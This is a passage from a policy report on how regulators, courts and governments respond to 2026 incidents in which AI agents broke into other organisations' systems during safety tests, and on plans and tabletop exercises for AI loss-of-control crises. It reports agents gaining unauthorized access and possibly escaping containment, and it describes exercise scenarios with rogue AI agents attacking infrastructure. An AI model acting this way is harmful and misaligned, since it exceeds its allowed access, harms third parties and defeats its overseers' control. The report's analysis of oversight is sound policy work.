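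This gives the FTC a way to enforce the Accord. A company that publicly promises an outside audit and skips it could be deceiving its customers, and the FTC has brought many cases against firms that broke their own published privacy policies. The FTC would not need a new law, but its commissioners would have to want to sue companies whose cooperation the president has praised.

The law used to protect FTC commissioners from being fired over such choices. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss them, overturning a 91-year-old precedent. The case arose because Trump had fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, according to the technology news site Techdirt. Lawyers at the law firm Wiley expect enforcement to shift more with each change of administration as presidential control grows, according to Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions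 About Its Mission*. Gold (2026), in *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*, reports doubts about how deep the AI inquiry will go, given the administration's light-touch approach.

Ferguson has shown little sign so far of going easy on the companies. In September he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law so they can agree to limit AI development (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law, and the FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce it. Ferguson's skepticism could therefore block a joint slowdown, which is a form of industry self-regulation, even though the task force he helps lead relies on self-regulation for nearly everything else.

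If the FTC closes the case without action, the two jobs will leave outsiders unable to tell whether the evidence was weak or the White House did not want a fight with companies it was working with. The FTC could reduce the doubt by publishing what it found, since it can issue reports on an industry without suing anyone.

### Lawsuits over a hack nobody ordered

The main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorization. In many of the 2026 cases, no human told the agent to break in or even suggested it. Johnson reports that this could keep prosecutors from charging anyone. Congress wrote the law in the 1980s for human hackers, and a court cannot convict an AI agent.

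OpenAI's decision to restart its tests after the July 5 alert makes a claim of carelessness much stronger. But the federal act requires intent, and the decision does little to show that anyone intended the break-in at Hugging Face. Hawley has suggested amending the act to make developers criminally liable for what their agents do.

If such a change exposed engineers to prison for an accident during a safety test, some companies would test less or keep quiet about what went wrong. Their silence would matter because most of what the public knows about the intrusions came from companies' own disclosures. Civil liability is a better fit because it compensates the victim and doesn't depend on what any one engineer intended.

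Two lawsuits are pursuing the same goal without Congress. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It seeks no money, only an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit but accepts that the breach was serious. The California law also refers to a person who "knowingly" gains access, so state of mind is an issue here too. The group must also persuade the court that it may sue over a break-in at someone else's company.

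On November 12 Public Citizen and other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits base their suit on California's law against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

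Public Citizen won its case over nuclear training rules in 1990 because Congress had already required them, but no statute requires AI companies to stop. A judge asked to halt an entire industry based on its executives' predictions would probably want far more evidence than the Interior Department had when it suspended drilling in 2010. The suit may achieve more if it reaches discovery, when the companies would have to hand over documents.

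### Europe's powers arrive on schedule

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and set August 2, 2026, as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing the law's requirements for general-purpose models. Hugging Face announced its breach 17 days before that date. The breach gave the Commission its first case under authority it had already been granted.

The Commission responded within weeks, and by August 26 it had asked more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about their safety and security measures and how they train their models (Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic also volunteered documents, but the Commission's AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human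 direction’* (Constantin (2026)). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

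The legal dispute is over the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development of a model before a company puts it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers conclude that the Commission cannot act on them.

The Commission could answer with two parts of the act. First, the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real internet, though by accident. Second, the act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing them, as well as from selling or using them. The European Commission (2026) states that developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, which would make little sense if the act covered nothing a company did before release.

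The second answer looks better because the Commission would not have to treat a failed containment as a field trial. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the Commission would still have to show that duties for models on the European market also cover an experimental model. A company could reply that the model it was testing in California had never been for sale in Europe, and the EU's courts may have to decide.

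The Commission's capacity is also limited. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández, a reporter for Agence Europe. The Commission does not expect its planned center for evaluating models to operate until 2027.

AI regulation in Europe is also less centralized than it looks from Washington. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* acknowledges that enforcement will depend on whether member states designate and fund those authorities.

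### Pledges, Britain and China

Five of the Accord's six signers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) had made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They were among 16 companies that agreed to publish frameworks for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies also promised to assess their models' risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. The pledge covered the right stage of development, but it had no auditor or penalties, and it did not prevent the intrusions of 2026.

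Governments had also grown further apart by the Paris summit, where about sixty countries signed the closing statement but the United States and Britain refused.

Britain relies mainly on the expertise of its AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and which tests companies' models by agreement. Anthropic's assessment of its four intrusions leaves out a separate incident that British government testers had reported, so at least one public body outside the United States could notice such behavior itself. But the institute cannot order a company to change anything. British prosecutors would also face the same problem with intent as American prosecutors, because the Computer Misuse Act of 1990 requires that a person intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorized.

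China regulates AI companies more tightly than either country. Since August 2023, providers of chatbots that could sway public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The government also has separate plans for AI emergencies. But the 2023 rules exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory's internal experiment would therefore fall outside these particular rules, as it might fall outside Europe's, even if Gallego is right that Beijing would never tolerate rogue agents in its economy.

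In July 2025 China also proposed its own candidate for an international authority, a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The United States is unlikely to accept a body that China hosts, and a rival proposal makes it harder for countries to agree on a single organization.

### Rivalry, redundancy or a stage before consolidation

Most of these bodies are not fighting one another. A company can answer a subpoena from California, a question from the EU and a demand from the FTC without disobeying any of them. Only the dispute over preemption fits the definition of a turf fight, because the administration wants to remove powers that states already use.

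The overlap is useful mainly because the investigators are vulnerable to different things.

| Body | What it can do | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Demand documents, sue, enforce orders | The president, who can dismiss its commissioners |
| State attorneys general | Demand documents and sue under state law | A federal statute that overrides their laws |
| House committees, from January | Compel testimony | A change of majority, or delay in the courts |
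| European Commission | Demand information, fine companies | EU judges who read the research exemption broadly |
| Private groups | Ask a court for an order | A judge who finds they have no right to sue |

No single decision could end all five inquiries. This has mattered more since the Supreme Court's June ruling, which left the federal investigator with the strongest legal powers dependent on the goodwill of a president who has chosen self-regulation.

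Several investigations, however, will add little if they all rely on the same evidence. Nguyen and colleagues observe that nearly everything known about the Hugging Face breach comes from OpenAI's report, a conference talk by its staff, the METR report that OpenAI invited, and a Hugging Face blog post. The subpoenas are valuable because they could produce new evidence.

There is also almost no overlapping oversight at the stage where the failure happened. Everyone in the table acts only after the harm. Many American authorities can respond to an incident, but nobody outside a company has clear authority to inspect or stop an internal experiment beforehand. The European Commission's claim to similar authority rests on the disputed exemption.

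Consolidation has unusual support from below. The attorneys general, the governors and senators from both parties have all asked for a stronger federal role in frontier safety, whereas in 2002 many of the agencies and committees that stood to lose authority resisted the merger. But the states want federal regulation while keeping their own laws, the White House wants to override state laws without much federal regulation, and each side can block the part it dislikes.

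A bill like Trahan's could satisfy enough of both to pass, by giving companies one national set of duties on audits and incidents and letting states keep stronger rules. Companies would still face those stronger state rules, so the industry has less reason to lobby for a federal minimum than for a federal law that bars them. If Congress does nothing, the states will probably add more laws, giving their sponsors something to defend when Congress considers a federal bill again.

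## Plans, exercises and arguments about a larger AI disaster

The agent intrusions of 2026 killed nobody and shut down no essential service, but researchers and governments are also preparing for an AI disaster that could do both. Some have written plans that would give particular bodies new powers, and others have run exercises in which officials respond to an invented crisis. Because governments usually draw on existing ideas after a disaster, the plans are a clue to who would control AI afterwards.

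### The financial crisis as a model

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that binding international rules on AI are close to impossible at present, because the United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty and China will not let outsiders examine its models. They think a crisis could briefly weaken both objections. Their most hopeful precedent is the financial crisis of 2007-08. It hit all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, and central banks, finance ministries and international forums already existed to deal with it.

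The 2008 financial crisis put a handful of officials in charge. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion in a three-page draft that would have barred courts from reviewing the secretary's decisions. Congress refused that draft but on October 3 passed a much longer bill with oversight bodies and some court review. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent huge sums under an emergency power that it had not used between the 1930s and 2008. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, held their first summit in November and set up the Financial Stability Board in April 2009 to watch for dangers to the financial system.

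The 2008 financial crisis concentrated decisions within three weeks, but control spread out again when Congress wrote the permanent rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 closed one weak banking regulator but created a consumer finance agency and a new council of regulators. It also barred the Federal Reserve from using its emergency power to rescue a single company. Months before Lehman failed, the Treasury had suggested merging the agencies that regulate securities and derivatives, but they stayed separate, largely because different congressional committees oversee them.

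Wilkinson and colleagues accept that authority concentrates only temporarily in a crisis, and that poorer countries had little say in the new financial rules. Their claim that equal harm made cooperation possible is less convincing, because China cooperated even though its economy grew by about 9 percent in 2009 while the American economy shrank. Fear of a worse collapse may explain the cooperation better than equal losses do.

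For AI, the proposal would give new authority and a formal role in crises to national safety institutes like Britain's. Governments would decide in advance which events trigger emergency powers. When such an event occurred, officials could demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their operations, subject to court review. The institutes' existing international network would supply teams of experts to respond across borders.

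The financial precedent weakens the case for this plan. Central banks gained power in 2008 because they already had money, staff and legal authority, whereas neither the British institute nor CAISI has any authority over companies. Unless governments strengthen the institutes beforehand, a crisis would probably give more power to the security agencies, which have all three. The paper recommends that governments strengthen the institutes now, but it also explains why they have so far done little about AI.

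The writers also want governments to draft treaties before they need them. Their example is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol, whose text the United States had prepared years earlier. The example shows the value of a ready draft, but no sudden disaster caused the agreement.

### An agency with two new powers

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) sets out a plan in three phases. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", which uses test results to argue, for example, that the model does not help amateurs attack the power grid. Any event that weakens a claim in that case would count as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. In the next phase, the company would have to report the incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it, and the agency could coordinate an emergency response.

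The agency would use two new powers after the danger had passed. An "intelligence-gathering" authority would let it examine the model and the company's documents to find the cause. A "security-strengthening" authority would let it order all the relevant companies to change their procedures, including those that had no incident. The plan would centralize authority, but it would not settle the dispute over which agency gets it, because Ortega does not name one.

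Ortega models the plan on nuclear power, aviation and biological research. But in American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can only recommend changes, while the Federal Aviation Administration writes the rules. Congress made the board fully independent in 1974 so that it could criticize the rule makers. An AI agency that did both jobs would sometimes have to investigate whether its own rules had failed.

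Ortega acknowledges two other problems. Companies would have a reason to make as few claims as possible, so the agency might need to review each case before release. The plan also covers only models already in public use, so it would have missed OpenAI's experiment unless the government extended it to internal use.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) addresses internal use but leaves most of the control with companies. Each company would create a team and a board to supervise how it uses its own most advanced systems, share some information with government, and prepare joint disaster plans. Stix and colleagues say they addressed companies to keep the report's scope narrow and were not arguing that companies are the best place for control. Ortega is a co-author, and the two proposals could work together. The White House Accord of September 2026 resembles the proposal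 in *AI Behind Closed Doors* but adds an outside auditor.

### Preparing without a forecast

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should ask what they must be able to do in many different disasters, instead of guessing which will come. It gives two examples to show why. Britain had a flu pandemic at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, but its plans did not allow for a virus that spreads from people without symptoms. After the September 11 attacks, 12 of the 15 scenarios that the United States used for national planning involved terrorism.

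The team listed 65 capabilities, each defined as an action applied to a target, such as containing a model already in use. It wrote scenarios in four classes: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control, and AI that helps a few people seize power. Within each class, the scenarios covered every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. The team then judged whether a government could use each capability in time, how well it would work, and whether anything could replace it.

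Researchers found that existing agencies could partly handle cyber and biological crises without special preparation, but were much less able to handle loss of control or a seizure of power. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, so a gap in one could defeat the whole response. The results are provisional because the researchers rated only those 13 capabilities, at most twice each, using their own judgment.

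Their rankings also bear on the White House task force. Mobilizing institutions ranked near the top under most of the priority rules they tried. But when they counted only actions that could decide the outcome, it qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a model in use. If that pattern holds, a body that only coordinates would rarely be enough on its own, though it would nearly always be useful.

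### China's chain of command

China has started to include AI in its national emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee published guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into four severity levels.

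The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator that issued the 2023 rules on chatbots, is the most likely lead agency. The emergency law would still give much of the first response to local governments, with higher levels taking over as the damage grows. This arrangement can delay bad news. In January 2020 the mayor of Wuhan said on state television that he had needed permission from higher authorities to release information about the new coronavirus.

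Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for an AI catastrophe underdeveloped because most of its rules deal with content and ordinary security. They want regulators to make developers state in advance which dangerous abilities would trigger extra safety measures. That would strengthen the central regulator but, like the laws in California and New York, leave much of the technical judgment to the companies.

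### Rehearsing a disaster

RAND, an American research institute, held 52 sessions of nine AI crisis scenarios in about a year, according to its researcher Rich Girven. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In each, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the president on national security. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts.

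The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible, and the players had to recommend a response. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

Their advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could not easily mobilize against China and cooperate with it at the same time.

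Players in all four sessions wanted to shut down dangerous machines but doubted that the government could do it. Companies, some of them foreign, made and ran the machines, and officials did not know which machines were vulnerable. The players wanted shutdown switches, a team that could quickly analyze an AI system, and a response plan written in advance. They wanted stronger central control but expected to need the companies' help to exercise it.

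European officials ran into the same dependence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. The government had funded and promoted its developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. The officials also had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. Then a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over the first company. Concentrating power in the cabinet would have done little about copies on private computers around the world.

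Other games simulate the period before a disaster. Academics have been developing Intelligence Rising since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Its players act as elected leaders, their advisers and the heads of technology companies, and choose how to develop AI over several decades. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games over four years. It reports that races between rivals were destabilizing, that companies' interests often conflicted with their governments', and that international cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe. These findings are the impressions of facilitators who also helped design the game, which is about racing.

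### What games cannot show

These exercises cannot show whether a crisis would centralize control, because the designers decide that in advance by choosing the roles. Players cast as the president's advisers discuss what the president should do. Nobody plays a governor who refuses, a judge who blocks an order or a committee chairman who wants the new agency's budget. The RAND games share the bias toward presidents and cabinets that 't Hart and colleagues found in crisis research.

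The games also end after two hours, long before agencies would start to fight over authority. Players have no budgets to lose, and RAND asked them only for "light roleplay" of their positions. RAND also adjusted the scenario between sessions, and its analysts decided afterwards which points had mattered. People asked what they lack in an imaginary emergency will almost always list new capabilities.

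The games are better at finding practical gaps, such as the lack of a list of machines to switch off. In June 2024, CISA held the federal government's first AI incident exercise with companies. More than 50 experts spent four hours practicing how to share information, according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024) from WaterISAC, the water industry's security center. Such practice could save time in a real attack, whoever ends up in charge.

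### Would a disaster bring strict rules?

In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore argues that an unprepared public will not see a disaster as a warning about AI, because people interpret events through what they already believe. She disagrees with the many people who worry about AI and expect a smaller disaster to finally bring strict rules. Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in frontier development.

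Elmore imagines an AI system that controls machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it decides that this would reduce costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update. Relatives suspect murder. Investigators find the cause after most people have stopped paying attention, and the public debate turns to end-of-life care. She argues that an event works as a warning only if it quickly gives people evidence they already know would confirm the danger and points to something they can do.

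A comment under the essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so people can disagree about whether it was a narrow escape or proof that the system is safe. Another commenter, Stefan Torges, was more hopeful about shocks and pointed out that ChatGPT's release set off a burst of policymaking, though little of it lasted.

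The dispute over whether OpenAI's agents escaped partly supports Elmore. But Trump created a task force while the dispute was still going on, so power can shift before people agree on what an event meant. Elmore's own example is hypothetical, and her conclusion suits an organization that educates the public. Still, the Columbine shooting produced the kind of dispute over causes that she predicts.

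Other advocates of a halt to frontier development have listed eight conditions for a disaster to make governments restrain AI itself:

1. The disaster is likely enough to happen.
2. It happens while governments still have time to act.
3. It makes a strong impression.
4. It is sudden, so that people do not get used to it gradually.
5. It surprises people enough to change their minds.
6. People blame AI for it, whether or not they are right.
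7. They turn against further AI development.
8. A worked-out policy is ready and has well-placed supporters.

These advocates doubt that the disasters people usually suggest would meet all of these conditions. Nobody has settled where COVID-19 came from, and showing that AI had helped create a virus would be harder still. After an attack on the power grid, governments might buy more AI to defend it. If an AI system won battles, other armies would want one.

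Nobody has tested the judgments in this list against past disasters. The conditions are also stricter than a change in who controls AI would require. For example, a military success could fail to meet the condition about public hostility and still move a great deal of power to the Pentagon.

### From September 11 to Iraq

In *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* (Buck, 2025), Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, looks at how a disaster can strengthen a group whose plans have little to do with the disaster's cause. In January 1998 the Project for the New American Century, a think tank, published a letter urging President Clinton to remove Saddam Hussein from power in Iraq. Its signers included Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, who later ran the Pentagon under George W. Bush. Before September 11 the signers were one faction among several. Bush had promised a "humble" foreign policy,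 and the State Department was cautious.

Iraq had no part in the attacks, but they seemed to confirm the faction's general view that hostile states were a danger and America should use its power against them. Vice President Dick Cheney feared that terrorists would use biological weapons next, and the administration persuaded itself and much of the country that Iraq had such weapons. Congress authorized force in October 2002, and the invasion began in March 2003. Inspectors found no stockpiles.

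Buck concludes from the Iraq War that an AI disaster could lead to drastic policies that do not address what went wrong. For example, an attack by people misusing AI might strengthen officials who mostly fear that AI itself will take over. They might then make bad policy or carry it out badly, as the Bush administration did in Iraq. Buck admits to not being an expert on the war, and one commenter objects that the essay leaves out oil.

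The essay also makes the public look more passive than it was. Officials chose Iraq as the target, but they did not have to create all the support for invading it. Gallup found that about half of Americans favored an invasion in February 2001 and about three-quarters did that November, almost a year before the White House's main campaign for war.

Having a plan ready is not enough, either. The State Department had organized 17 working groups of Iraqi exiles and experts to plan for the country after Saddam. In January 2003 Bush gave control of postwar Iraq to the Pentagon, which largely ignored their work. The Pentagon had the advantage because Bush trusted it and it would have the troops in the country. Even good AI plans may be ignored if their supporters hold no office. The Patriot Act is a more typical case, in which the Justice Department gained several surveillance powers it had wanted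 for years.

### How the kind of disaster matters

The agencies that would respond first in the United States depend heavily on what goes wrong.

| Disaster | Who would probably act first | What they would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack using AI | The FBI, CISA, the NSA and the industry's own regulator | One clear leader |
| Disease created with AI's help | State health departments and the CDC, with the FBI if they suspected an attack | Proof that AI was involved |
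| Loss of control over a system | Its developer, then the White House | Clear legal power to shut down the model or the computers running it |
| Accident with a military system | The Pentagon | Outside scrutiny, because much of the evidence would be secret |

After a cyberattack, several existing agencies would probably each get another rule or budget, as happened after the attacks of 2017 to 2022. After a disease outbreak, new rules might apply mostly to laboratories and companies that sell synthetic DNA. AI developers could escape the new rules if the outbreak's origin stayed in dispute.

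A loss of control over an AI system leaves the most room for a new central authority because no agency is now responsible for handling one, so none would be defending its role. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined how the federal government could detect and prepare for such an event, but planning for what comes afterwards is recent. Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little work on what to do once a system is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing it and limiting the damage. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a simulation in which players had only ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a laboratory, along with signs of foreign interference (*Responding to the Unknown*). Officials in that position would need the developer's engineers to tell them what had happened. The federal government could therefore gain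 authority while becoming more dependent on one company.

A military accident would probably do the least to change who controls AI. The armed forces already control their own systems, and secrecy would keep many accidents from becoming focusing events. An accident that killed foreign civilians or nearly started a war would be harder to hide and could revive interest in a treaty.

Officials may not know at first what kind of disaster they face. Players in the RAND exercise learned only after a week that rogue agents had caused the attack. By then, a real government might have moved ships toward Taiwan and put the Pentagon in charge. It would then have to reverse both decisions while asking China for help.
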